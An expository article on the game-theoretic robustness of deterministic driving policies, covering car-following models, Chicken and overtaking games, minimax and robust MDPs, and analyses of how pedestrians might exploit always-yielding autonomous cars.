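# Game-theoretic robustness of deterministic driving policies in adversarial environments

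## Driving as a game, and what a deterministic policy is

A driving policy is the rule an automated vehicle uses to choose its actions from what it observes, such as its own speed, the positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights. The policy is deterministic if the same situation always produces the same action. Engineers can inspect such a rule and reproduce its behaviour in a test, but other people can also learn it and plan around what the car will do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose, can be used to analyse how much time or safety the car loses as a result.

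Driving has this structure wherever two road users want the same piece of road. Whether a driver should merge into a gap depends on whether the car behind will brake, and whether a pedestrian should step out depends on whether the approaching car will stop. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on how cars can anticipate pedestrians, describes how ordinary prediction can lead to an endless regress in these situations. A planner can model where the pedestrian will walk, then what the pedestrian expects of the car, then what the pedestrian thinks the car expects, and so on. Game theory avoids the regress by looking directly for strategies that are best responses to each other. The review adds that this matters mainly in crowded places, since many stretches of driving involve little interaction.

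Tests of planning software, the part of an automated car that chooses its path and speed, give some idea of how much other drivers' behavior matters. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested the same planners both among simulated cars that follow a fixed formula and among cars steered by a model trained to react more as people do. On a set of hard scenes, the score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, fell from 75.19 with the formula-driven cars to 67.33 with the model-driven ones, while that of GC-PGP, a planner trained on data, rose from 42.80 to 46.13. The traffic may not explain all of this. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) attributes part of such shifts to the scoring, because some sub-scores reward closeness to what a recorded human driver did, which becomes harder to follow once the surrounding cars react.

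### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

The standard model of a single decision maker is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, defines a stationary deterministic policy as one that assigns a single action to each state. A stationary randomised policy, also called stochastic, assigns a probability distribution over actions to each state, and the decision maker draws a new action from it at each visit to that state. With three actions (brake, hold speed, accelerate) and ten states, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, deterministic policies and infinitely many stochastic ones.

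A deterministic policy can use memory. If a car waits five seconds at a junction and then creeps forward, the wait is part of the situation, and the policy is deterministic as long as the same situation, including the wait, always leads to the same action.

A player can also randomise only once, by drawing a whole deterministic policy at the start of the game and following it throughout. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2011) distinguishes this from a stochastic policy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over fixed strategies, from which the player draws one. For example, an operator might toss a coin each morning to decide whether a car will drive by a patient rule or a pushy one. Nobody can know the rule before the toss, but people who have watched the car until noon may well know it.

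With several players, the Markov decision process becomes a stochastic game. Each player has its own actions and rewards, and the players' combined actions determine each player's reward and the next state. In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' interests conflict only in part. Bowling and Veloso give the example of two people choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, where each prefers a different one. If they go to the same concert, the person who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different concerts, both get 0.

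Write $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the total reward that player $i$ can expect from policy $\pi_i$ when the others follow the policies $\pi_{-i}$. The policy $\pi_i$ is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$ if no alternative $\pi_i'$ does better:

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } \pi_i'.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. An equilibrium can still produce slow traffic or heavily favour one side, and a game may have several equilibria.

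Littman notes in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, so a lone decision maker loses nothing by using one. This guarantee doesn't hold when there is an opponent, and Bowling and Veloso write that deterministic policies "can often be exploited in multiagent settings". Whether a deterministic driving policy is exploited on the road depends on the policy and on what other road users want.

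### A fixed rule in numbers: the Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for how a car follows the one ahead of it. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing presented it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, where they used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways, and they class it as a deterministic model. In its simpler form it gives the car's acceleration as

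$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed it would keep on an empty road, $s$ the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the rate at which it is closing that gap. The settings are the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable deceleration $b$, the minimum gap $s_0$, the headway $T$ (the time gap the car tries to keep) and an exponent $\delta$, usually 4. The speed term reduces the acceleration to zero as the car nears $v_0$. The gap term makes the car brake when $s$ falls well below the desired gap $s^*$.

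A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a headway of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and an exponent of 4. The car ahead has the same speed, so $\Delta v = 0$ and the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m. The speed term is (20/30)⁴ ≈ 0.198. At a gap of 40 m, the gap term is (32/40)² = 0.64 and the acceleration is 1.5 × (1 − 0.198 − 0.64) ≈ +0.24 m/s², so the car closes the gap gently. If another driver, also at 20 m/s, then cuts in 15 m ahead, the gap term rises to (32/15)² ≈ 4.55 and the acceleration drops to about −5.6 m/s², which is hard braking.

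Anyone who knows the formula and its settings can calculate this braking before changing lanes. They can also work backwards and choose, within wide limits, how hard the car behind will brake. With the same settings, cutting in at about 22 m makes it brake at 2 m/s², and cutting in at about 13 m makes it brake at 8 m/s². Relative speed also matters a great deal. If the merging driver is 2 m/s faster than the car behind, and $b$ is 2 m/s², the 15 m cut-in makes that car brake at only about 1.6 m/s².

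Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, regarded this reaction as a defect. They simulated a cut-in that left a 10 m gap, with both cars travelling at 80 km/h. The IDM car braked at up to 8 m/s², the physical limit they assumed, although the gap was not closing. They traced the overreaction to the formula's worst-case assumption that the car ahead may suddenly brake to a standstill, which human drivers mostly trust will not happen. To recognise when the IDM overreacts, their modified rule uses the more optimistic assumption that the car ahead will keep its present acceleration for the next few seconds. In the same cut-in, a car using this rule braked at no more than 2 m/s².

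The softer rule's drawback is that it can allow a smaller gap. When a car cut in 30 km/h slower than the car behind, the gap shrank to 4 m under the softer rule, compared with 5.5 m under the IDM. Both rules are deterministic, so most of the unnecessary braking was removed by a better formula, without adding randomness. When a fixed rule performs badly, the problem may therefore be its formula rather than its determinism.

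The IDM is old but still in use. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) cites earlier comparisons that rated it and its variants more accurate and robust than other models, and *nuPlan-R* uses it both as a planner under test and to control simulated traffic. The IDM controls only speed along the lane, so it is far from a complete driving policy. A neural network that always outputs its highest-scoring manoeuvre is deterministic in the same sense, although its braking can't be calculated by hand.

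### Chicken at a crossing

In the cut-in, one driver moves first and the other reacts. At a crossing without signals, the car and the pedestrian may have to decide at about the same moment. The usual model is Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Camara and colleagues describe a version that Fox and co-workers built for cars and pedestrians, in which each side chooses between slowing down and continuing. In laboratory experiments, people played this game on foot, and the researchers fitted a single number to their behaviour, the ratio between the value of avoiding a collision and the value of saving time.

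The table below represents that trade-off with numbers chosen by hand. Payoffs are in seconds, with the car's listed first, and a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds for each side. That is far too small for a real crash, but a larger loss would not change the argument.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −2 |
| **Car yields** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

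Suppose the car always yields. A pedestrian who knows this gets 0 by going and −1 by yielding, so the best response is to go, and the car loses 2 seconds. The same happens at every later crossing where the pedestrian knows the rule, so thirty such encounters on one trip delay the car by a minute. The car would lose only 1 second if the pedestrian did not know the rule and yielded out of caution.

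Once the pedestrian goes, yielding is still the right choice for the car, because the alternative is a crash. "Car yields, pedestrian goes" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the car cannot do better by changing only its own policy. "Car goes, pedestrian yields" is also an equilibrium, which a car could reach if it could visibly commit to going first. In a third equilibrium, each side goes with a small probability. The payoffs do not determine which of these will occur. Camara and colleagues point to this as a gap in descriptive models when engineers want to use them to control a car, because the model may allow several equilibria and the car has to act on one.

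In every outcome in the table without a crash, the two sides' losses add up to 2 seconds, so one side can save time only by delaying the other. Their only shared interest is in avoiding the crash.

### Who the opponent is

The pedestrian in the table is self-interested. They want to cross quickly and unhurt, and they exploit the car's rule only as far as that helps. A driver who cuts in because the car behind will brake is also self-interested, as are most people an automated car will meet.

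A malicious attacker gains when the car loses. If the pedestrian's payoffs in the table become the car's losses, the game is zero-sum, and the ranking of the car's fixed rules changes. A car known always to go loses nothing against a self-interested pedestrian, whose best response is to yield. The same car loses 100 against an attacker who does not mind the crash, perhaps because the "pedestrian" is a dummy. A car that always yields loses 2 seconds against either. Camara and colleagues recount that Isaacs's early "homicidal taxi driver" problem reversed the roles, making the vehicle the attacker and asking how it should drive to hit a pedestrian. They explain that the taxi disguised work on missile defence so that it could be published.

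A scenario generator is software that chooses the behaviour of other road users to make the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test) fail. It doesn't need to reach a destination or avoid injury, and it can try repeatedly against a fixed policy. Littman took the same approach in a small simulated soccer game, where he froze a trained policy and then trained a "challenger" to beat it. One policy had won 99.4% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but it won none against its challenger. He argued that it lost largely because its training method could produce only deterministic play.

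The failures a generator finds depend on how its designers define failure. If they count only collisions, it will find nothing wrong with the always-yielding car in the table, which never crashes but loses 2 seconds whenever it meets an informed pedestrian. A self-interested person would find this weakness at once, and would gain nothing from most of the crashes that a generator looks for.

### Deterministic and predictable

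A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same action for the same input. It is predictable if other people can foresee that action, which depends on what they know as well as on the policy.

Sensor noise can make a fixed rule look random. The IDM car in the cut-in reacts to the gap it measures. When the true gap is 15 m, it brakes at about 5.6 m/s² if its radar reads correctly, 6.6 m/s² if it reads 14 m, and 4.8 m/s² if it reads 16 m. A bystander could therefore see the car react differently to identical cut-ins even though its rule hasn't changed. Bowling and Veloso list other limitations of real robots that would have a similar effect, including slow response and poor wheel traction. Outsiders may also not know the whole rule. Kesting and colleagues report that their modified IDM went into real test cars "with some further confidential extensions", so a reader of the published formula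 could have estimated those cars' braking but not computed it exactly.

A stochastic policy can still be predictable. If a car decides at random whether to yield at each crossing, but yields 95% of the time, a pedestrian who expects it to yield will usually be right. People can also infer what others will do without a published formula for their behaviour. In a study of real encounters by Nathanael and co-workers, which Camara and colleagues summarise, drivers could confidently infer a pedestrian's intention from a turn of the head alone in 52% of cases.

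An opponent rarely needs to know the whole policy. Bowling and Veloso mention that many mobile robots are hard-wired to stop when an obstacle comes too close. A pedestrian who has watched a car stop for people several times can choose the best response in the Chicken table without knowing the car's headway setting or braking curve.

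## When a fixed rule does worse than a random one

A lone decision maker loses nothing by following a deterministic policy, but a player with an opponent sometimes does. In a zero-sum game the loss has an exact size. Let the car pick a fixed strategy $x$ from a finite list while the opponent picks a strategy $y$, and let $u(x,y)$ be the car's payoff, so that the opponent receives $-u(x,y)$. An opponent who knows that the car will play $x$ chooses the $y$ that makes $u(x,y)$ smallest. The most the car can guarantee with a fixed strategy is therefore

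$$v_{\text{fixed}} = \max_x \min_y u(x,y).$$

The car can also draw its strategy at random, taking each $x$ with probability $p(x)$. If the opponent knows these probabilities but has to act before seeing the draw, the most the car can guarantee on average is

$$v_{\text{mixed}} = \max_p \min_y \sum_x p(x)\,u(x,y).$$

Both numbers are maximin values, meaning the most a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives*, Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) point out that the mixed value is never lower than the fixed one and can be arbitrarily larger. This is because playing a single strategy with probability 1 is itself a mixed strategy, so allowing mixed strategies only adds options. They applied the mixed version to a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. The difference between the two values is how much randomising raises the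 result the car can guarantee.

The opponent may randomise as well, taking each $y$ with probability $q(y)$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite zero-sum game

$$\max_p \min_q \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,u(x,y) = \min_q \max_p \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,u(x,y).$$

By the minimax theorem, if both sides play optimally in a two-player zero-sum game, the car's expected result is the same whether it or its opponent reveals its probabilities first. A player who randomises correctly therefore loses nothing if the other side learns the probabilities, and only has to hide the draw. Fixed strategies lack this property. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who announces "heads" in advance is certain to lose, whereas a player who announces a fair toss breaks even on average.

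### An overtaking game

A car comes up behind a slower one and can overtake on the left, overtake on the right, or brake and stay behind. The driver ahead wants to hold it up and drifts left or right at the same moment as the car makes its choice. The car scores 1 for passing on the open side, $c$ for trying the blocked side, and 0.3 for braking.

| Car's payoff | Driver ahead drifts left | Driver ahead drifts right |
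|---|---|---|
| **Overtake left** | $c$ | 1 |
| **Overtake right** | 1 | $c$ |
| **Brake** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first case is $c = 0$, where a blocked attempt gains nothing and does no harm. If the car always goes left, the driver ahead drifts left and the car gets 0. Always going right fails in the same way, so braking is the best fixed choice and guarantees 0.3. A car that chooses left or right with equal probability finds its side open half the time, whichever way the driver ahead drifts. This guarantees an average of 0.5, which is 0.2 more than braking. No other mix guarantees more, because the driver ahead can also choose a side with equal probability, which limits either overtake to an average of 0.5.

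The probabilities have to be right. If the car goes left 70% of the time and the driver ahead notices, he drifts left every time and the car's average drops to 0.3, the same as it would get by braking.

For other values of $c$, the even mix guarantees $(1+c)/2$, which is more than 0.3 only if $c$ is above −0.4. Below that, braking every time beats every mix, because adding any overtaking lowers the guaranteed payoff. Randomising therefore helps only when a wrong guess does little harm. If a crash counts as −100 and a blocked attempt ends in a crash with probability $r$ and otherwise counts as 0, then $c = -100r$, and the coin toss is better than braking only when $r$ is below 0.4%. A real crash is worse than a hundred times the benefit of passing one slow car, so the true threshold would be lower.

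One player's best strategy can be fixed while the other's is random. When $c$ is very low, the car should always brake, but the driver ahead still has to be unpredictable, because if he always drifted left, the car would pass on the right.

All of this assumes a driver who wants to block. If drivers on some road drift left 80% of the time whatever the car does, then with $c = 0$ overtaking on the right has an expected payoff of 0.8, and every mix has a lower one. Against any behaviour that does not depend on the car's strategy, a mix's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the manoeuvres in it, so the best of those manoeuvres does at least as well alone. A car gains from randomising only if somebody would adapt to its fixed rule, or if its designers want a guarantee against the worst case because they do not know how others will behave.

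### What the other driver sees before acting

The coin toss in the overtaking game works because both drivers commit at the same moment. Suppose instead that the driver ahead watches his mirror, waits until the car pulls out, and still has time to block it. Either overtake then pays $c$, and it makes no difference whether the car chose its side by a rule or by a coin. In general, if the opponent sees the draw, the car's average is

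$$\sum_x p(x)\,\min_y u(x,y) \;\le\; \max_x \min_y u(x,y),$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Mixing gains nothing, and with $c = 0$ the car is back to braking for 0.3.

If the driver ahead has to drift first and the car can see which way he went, the car can follow a deterministic rule ("pass where there is room"), take the open side and earn 1. Randomising helps only when each side has to commit without seeing what the other has done. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) describes the corresponding result for games in which a leader moves first. The leader can benefit from randomising when the follower sees only the probabilities of the leader's decisions, not the decision taken.

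Traffic often lies between these extremes. Suppose the driver ahead notices the manoeuvre in time with probability $s$ and otherwise has to guess. With $c = 0$, the even mix earns nothing when he notices and 0.5 on average when he doesn't, for an expected payoff of $(1-s)/2$. For the mix to do better than braking, $s$ must be below 0.4. A lane change takes a few seconds and an attentive driver usually reacts faster than that, so a randomly chosen side may not stay hidden long enough to help much.

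If people can watch the car drive, it has to choose its rule at random at each encounter. Choosing once each morning stops helping after people have seen the car drive that day, because they can infer the rule.

The car can randomize its choices without a physical source of randomness. Computers usually generate random-looking numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a secret number, the seed. The car gets the full benefit of randomizing against anyone who lacks the seed and cannot work it out, but anyone who has the seed faces a car that follows a fixed rule.

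### Games in which the players take turns

In many games, such as chess, players move one at a time and see everything that has happened so far. If such a game is finite, fixed strategies always suffice, and the proof gives a procedure for finding them, called backward induction.

In a three-step version of the overtaking game, the car first either brakes, which scores 0.3, or starts to pull out on the left. If it pulls out, the driver ahead sees this and either holds his line or drifts left to block it. If he holds his line, the car passes and scores 1. If he blocks, the car can push on, which scores −5, or drop back, which scores 0.2 because it has lost a little time.

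The calculation starts from the last decision. A blocked car drops back, because 0.2 is better than −5. The driver ahead can foresee this, so he blocks, which leaves the car with 0.2 instead of 1. The car therefore brakes at its first decision, because braking gives it 0.3 and pulling out gives it 0.2. At every step, the player chooses between known payoffs, and tossing a coin would give an average of them, which is never better than the best one for that player. The value of the game is 0.3, and both players can secure it with fixed strategies.

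The argument still holds when the game includes chance events. If a blocked car skids with some known probability, the calculation uses the expected payoff over skidding and not skidding. The procedure also works in general-sum games, where each player compares their own payoffs, and it gives a Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies.

The procedure fails when a player must move without knowing what the other has just done. In Littman's soccer game, both players choose their moves before either move takes effect. A defender who knows which way the attacker always goes can block that path in advance, so a deterministic attacker has a weakness it would not have if the players took turns.

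### Continuous motion and Isaacs' condition

Road users do not take turns, and they do not commit to whole manoeuvres at one instant either. They steer, accelerate and brake continuously while watching each other. A differential game models this. The state $z$ holds the positions and speeds, the car applies a control $a$ (its steering and acceleration), the opponent applies a control $b$, and the state changes at the rate

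$$\dot z = f(z,a,b).$$

The car collects a payoff $\ell(z,a,b)$ per second and perhaps another at the end, and the opponent wants to minimize the total.

Rufus Isaacs, who also devised the taxi problem, worked out much of the theory of these games. The condition named after him requires that for every state $z$ and every vector $\lambda$

$$\max_a \min_b \big[\lambda \cdot f(z,a,b) + \ell(z,a,b)\big] = \min_b \max_a \big[\lambda \cdot f(z,a,b) + \ell(z,a,b)\big].$$

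The vector $\lambda$ gives how much the car's future prospects improve when each part of the state changes slightly. The expression in brackets is therefore the car's gain per second from the current pair of controls, including both the immediate payoff and the change in its future prospects. On the left, the opponent sees the car's current control before choosing its own. On the right, the car sees the opponent's. If the two sides are equal, a driver who already knows both vehicles' positions and speeds gains nothing from also seeing the other's current control.

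Neither player then needs to be unpredictable. Under some technical assumptions (limits on the controls, and motion that varies smoothly with the state), the game has a single value, and each player can get as close to it as they like with a deterministic rule that reacts to the current state at short enough intervals.

The condition holds whenever the two controls enter separately, so that $f(z,a,b) = f_1(z,a) + f_2(z,b)$ and the payoff splits in the same way. The bracket is then a sum of one part that only the car can affect and one that only the opponent can affect, and the order of choosing makes no difference. Ordinary vehicles fit this description, because each driver's pedals and steering wheel move only that driver's own vehicle. For two cars in a lane with gap $s$, speeds $v_1$ (behind) and $v_2$ (in front) and accelerations $a$ and $b$,

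$$\dot s = v_2 - v_1, \qquad \dot v_1 = a, \qquad \dot v_2 = b,$$

and no term contains both $a$ and $b$. If the payoff depends only on positions and speeds, Isaacs' condition is satisfied. Isaacs's taxi and pedestrian satisfy it too. Reachability analysis, a method for working out from which situations a car can avoid a collision whatever the others do, uses games of this form.

The condition fails when the payoff depends on how the two controls match at the same instant. Let $a$ and $b$ each be +1 (left) or −1 (right), and let the car gain $-ab$ per second, so it wins when the two choose different sides. The car gets −1 per second if the opponent sees its choice first, and +1 if it sees the opponent's choice first. This is repeated matching pennies, and randomising helps as much as it does in a single round.

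The table for the overtaking game has the same structure, since each driver picks a side without seeing the other's choice and the payoff depends on whether the sides match. On a real road, both drivers can see the cars' positions. When the overtaking car edges left, the driver ahead can do the same, and a deterministic rule for when to go and when to give up can do as well as any random one. This argument assumes that drivers see the whole state and respond without delay, but people look away from their mirrors, have blind spots and take time to react. The longer these lapses and delays last relative to the manoeuvre, the more the situation resembles the table and the more a hidden random choice can help.

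### Uncertain probabilities as the opponent

A planner may have to guard against a worst case even when nobody is working against it, because the transition probabilities in its Markov decision process, such as how often a driver ahead gives way, are estimates that may be wrong. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible ones and scores each policy by its worst result over that set, as if an adversary had chosen the probabilities. Whether a deterministic policy can do as well as a randomized one depends on how freely this imagined adversary can choose them.

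In the simplest case the adversary chooses separately for each state and each action, and the set of probabilities is then (s,a)-rectangular. Each action $a$ in state $s$ has its own worst case,

$$m(s,a) = \min_{P \in \mathcal P_{sa}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

where $\mathcal P_{sa}$ is the set of plausible probabilities for that action, $r$ is the immediate reward, $v(s')$ is the value of the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy that takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ earns $\sum_a \pi(a)\,m(s,a)$, which is an average of fixed numbers, so the policy may as well take the best action every time. Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, established in 2005 that a deterministic optimal policy always exists in this case, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision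 Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains the result in terms of the order of play. The adversary can set each action's probabilities to their worst without knowing which action the decision maker prefers, so moving second gives it no advantage.

The argument no longer works if the adversary makes a single choice that covers all the actions in a state, an assumption known as s-rectangularity. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that randomised policies can then do strictly better, as *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) recounts. In the overtaking game, suppose the unknown quantity is the chance that the driver ahead drifts left. Any change in it that makes overtaking on the left worse makes overtaking on the right better, so the expected result of picking a side with equal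 probability stays the same.

If a modeller gave each side its own unknown chance of being blocked, the worst case would have both sides blocked at once, although one driver cannot block both. The car would then brake, and randomising would appear to have no value. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* mentions that much of the research and many applications have used sets of this kind, called (s,a)-rectangular, partly because more general problems are so hard to compute. A designer who adopts this assumption will always find that a deterministic policy is good enough, but that result follows from the assumption and may not hold on a real road.

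*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example with two actions and one unknown number $p$. At $p = 1$ the first action always succeeds and the second never does, and at $p = 0$ the reverse holds. Success is worth 1 with the first action and 2 with the second. The policy can try again after a failure, but each step of delay halves the value. A policy that always takes the same action guarantees only 0, because that action may never succeed. Taking the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 73%, and the second otherwise guarantees about 0.85. When a single unknown number governs a state, a policy needs to mix at most two actions there. In general, the number of actions it needs to mix is at most one more than the number of dimensions in which the probabilities can vary.

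The guarantee of 0 applies only to deterministic policies without memory. A deterministic policy that alternates between the two actions, starting with the first, until one succeeds guarantees 0.8 as long as $p$ stays the same. If the adversary can change $p$ at every step and knows the schedule, its guarantee falls to 0, while the random policy still guarantees 0.85.

Memory can even help more than randomness. In another example from the same work, a decision maker repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which one always leads to a good state and which always leads to a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible total is 4.74. The best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and gets 2.37. A deterministic policy that tries one action and then uses whichever one proved right gets at least 3.84, and tossing a coin for the first attempt only raises that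 to 4.29 on average. Likewise, a car that remembers how a driver behaved has little need to randomize if his habits are fixed, but it does need to if he changes his behaviour in response to the car's rule.

### The average and the outcome actually drawn

A mixed strategy can improve the average payoff the car is guaranteed, but never the worst payoff it could get on a single attempt. In the overtaking game with $c = 0$, the coin toss guarantees 0.5 on average, but any single attempt may be blocked and yield 0, which is less than the 0.3 from braking. The same holds in every game, because the car will sometimes draw each fixed strategy in the mix, and none of them has a worst case better than $v_{\text{fixed}}$.

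The average may be the right measure for the operator of a large fleet. Over 100 encounters with fresh draws, a car that tosses a coin can expect 50 successful passes, give or take 5, for a total payoff of 50, compared with 30 for braking. But a passenger who makes the journey once gets only one draw. If the bad outcome is a serious crash, successful passes by other cars in the fleet don't help the people in that car.

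Delage and colleagues examined how the case for randomising depends on how a decision maker measures risk when there is no strategic opponent. If the decision maker knows the probabilities, randomising doesn't help when the measure is the expected payoff, the worst possible outcome, value-at-risk (a loss that will be exceeded only with a chosen small probability) or conditional value-at-risk (the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes).

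Choosing at random can give a worse result on the last of these measures. In one of their examples, restated here as delays, one route always adds a minute, while another adds two minutes a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The average delay over the worst half of outcomes is one minute on either route, but 1.25 minutes for a driver who tosses a coin to choose between them.

A random choice can do better than a fixed one when the probabilities are unknown and the decision maker plans for the worst of them. Delage and colleagues give the example of an urn holding red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour and draws a ball, paying $1 if the colours match and receiving $1 if they do not. If the player always names red, the worst-case expected result is −$1, because the urn may contain only red balls. If the player tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, the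 expected result is $0 whatever is in the urn. With ten possible colours and a fair ten-sided die, the expected result rises to +$0.80.

In a less artificial example, a manager picks one of five projects whose chances of success are uncertain. Choosing the best single project guarantees an expected $0.50 million, while choosing randomly among three guarantees an expected $1.48 million. The example limits the total error in the probabilities, so errors can ruin any one of the three projects but not all three at once. Choosing randomly therefore exposes the manager to only part of the damage.

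The paper proves that examples like these exist for a very wide class of risk measures calculated using worst-case probabilities. The proof requires a mild continuity condition, which every measure studied in the paper meets except the one that depends only on the worst possible outcome. Under that measure, flipping a coin doesn't help the player at the urn, who can still lose the dollar.

Randomising also adds nothing when a good compromise is available. If driving at 60 km/h does at least as well in every scenario as the average result of driving at 50 and at 70, the car can drive at 60 instead of choosing between the other two speeds at random. Delage and colleagues prove a general version of this for convex problems, in which any blend of two options is itself an option. Passing the car ahead on the left or the right allows no such compromise, because a path midway between the two would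 hit it.

A car that randomises has to act on the result. The paper describes a manager whose risk measure penalises results below the average. The manager's best plan is a lottery that gives project 1 an 81% chance and project 4 a 19% chance. Once the lottery has picked either of them, project 2 looks better, so the manager is tempted to ignore the result. A planner that ranks actions by their worst case would have the same problem in the overtaking game. If the coin comes up "left", the worst case of going left is 0 and braking gives 0.3, so a planner that recalculates at this point will brake. It will also brake after "right". To get the average of 0.5, the car has to pull out on whichever side came up.

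## How people respond to a car that always yields

In the Chicken table, a car that always yields loses two seconds to every pedestrian who knows its rule. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to analyse how pedestrians would interact with automated cars in a city full of such cars, and concluded that pedestrians would have the advantage. The article first appeared online in October 2016, before driverless taxis were common, so its conclusion is a prediction based on people's incentives.

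### Millard-Ball's argument

On most streets today, pedestrians give way to cars even where they have the right of way, as Millard-Ball (2016) observes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, his summary of his own article. A pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision than a driver and cannot be sure that the driver will stop. Drivers do not usually want to hit anyone, but a particular driver may be distracted, drunk or a sociopath, according to the UC Santa Cruz press release *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

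A very small doubt is enough to make waiting the better choice. Suppose the pedestrian in the Chicken table expects the car to yield but thinks it will fail to do so with probability $\varepsilon$. If a crash counts as a loss of $L$ seconds, stepping out costs the pedestrian $L\varepsilon$ seconds on average and waiting costs $1+\varepsilon$. Stepping out is better only when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{L-1}.$$

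If a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds, as in the table, the doubt has to be below about 1%. If a crash counts as a loss of a million seconds, or about twelve days, the doubt has to be below one in a million.

An automated car that is always sober, attentive and law-abiding would remove this doubt. Pedestrians could then cross whenever the car had room to stop, and could slow a cautious car by stepping into the street or just moving unpredictably. Millard-Ball points out that a good way to win at Chicken is to be someone who would rather die than swerve, which an automated car cannot be. Its manufacturer also has a financial reason to make it cautious. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, reported that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their automated vehicles.

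Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises three possible futures described by Millard-Ball. In the first, pedestrians dominate city centres, cars drop their passengers at the edge, and walking becomes faster than driving. In the second, cities protect the flow of traffic with fences, tickets for jaywalking and rules that make law-breaking pedestrians liable for accidents. In the third, many people keep driving themselves. Pedestrians would still be wary of human drivers, who would therefore get through town faster than automated cars, and some people would prefer the faster trip to reading email on the way.

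The argument depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* mentions that Volvo had chosen not to mark the automated cars in its pilot programme, which would make people more hesitant to step out. If pedestrians can't tell the cars apart, there must be "sufficiently few human drivers in the mix", as quoted in TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*. "Sufficiently few" could mean very few. If 99% of cars are automated and always stop, and one human driver in 10,000 fails to, a pedestrian faces a one-in-a-million risk that the car won't stop. With a crash valued at a million seconds, that risk is only just low enough to make stepping out worthwhile.

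The car must also have enough distance to brake, and the pedestrian must not expect a fine. Even then, Millard-Ball does not expect everyone to take advantage. He told The Register, in *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), that some people would let the cars through while others would assert their legal rights. He said automated cars would still be viable in cities, but slower.

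### Payoffs that make the car stop

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, expressed the argument as a game with numerical payoffs. A cyclist reaches a zebra crossing as a vehicle approaches. The cyclist can yield, get off and walk across, or cycle across, and the vehicle can stop or go. Both choose at the same time, and the cyclist can see whether the vehicle is automated or has a human driver. Michieli and Badia chose the payoffs by hand, and the cyclist's are as follows.

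| Cyclist | Automated car stops | Automated car goes | Human driver stops | Human driver goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yields** | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| **Walks** | 15 | −400 | 15 | −400 |
| **Cycles** | 20 | −500 | 20 | −500 |

The automated car's payoff is −500 for hitting a pedestrian and −300 for hitting a cyclist. If the cyclist yields, the car gets 10 for stopping and slightly less for driving on. Stopping is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that the car does better by stopping than by driving on, whatever the cyclist does. A cyclist who knows this rides across and gets a payoff of 20.

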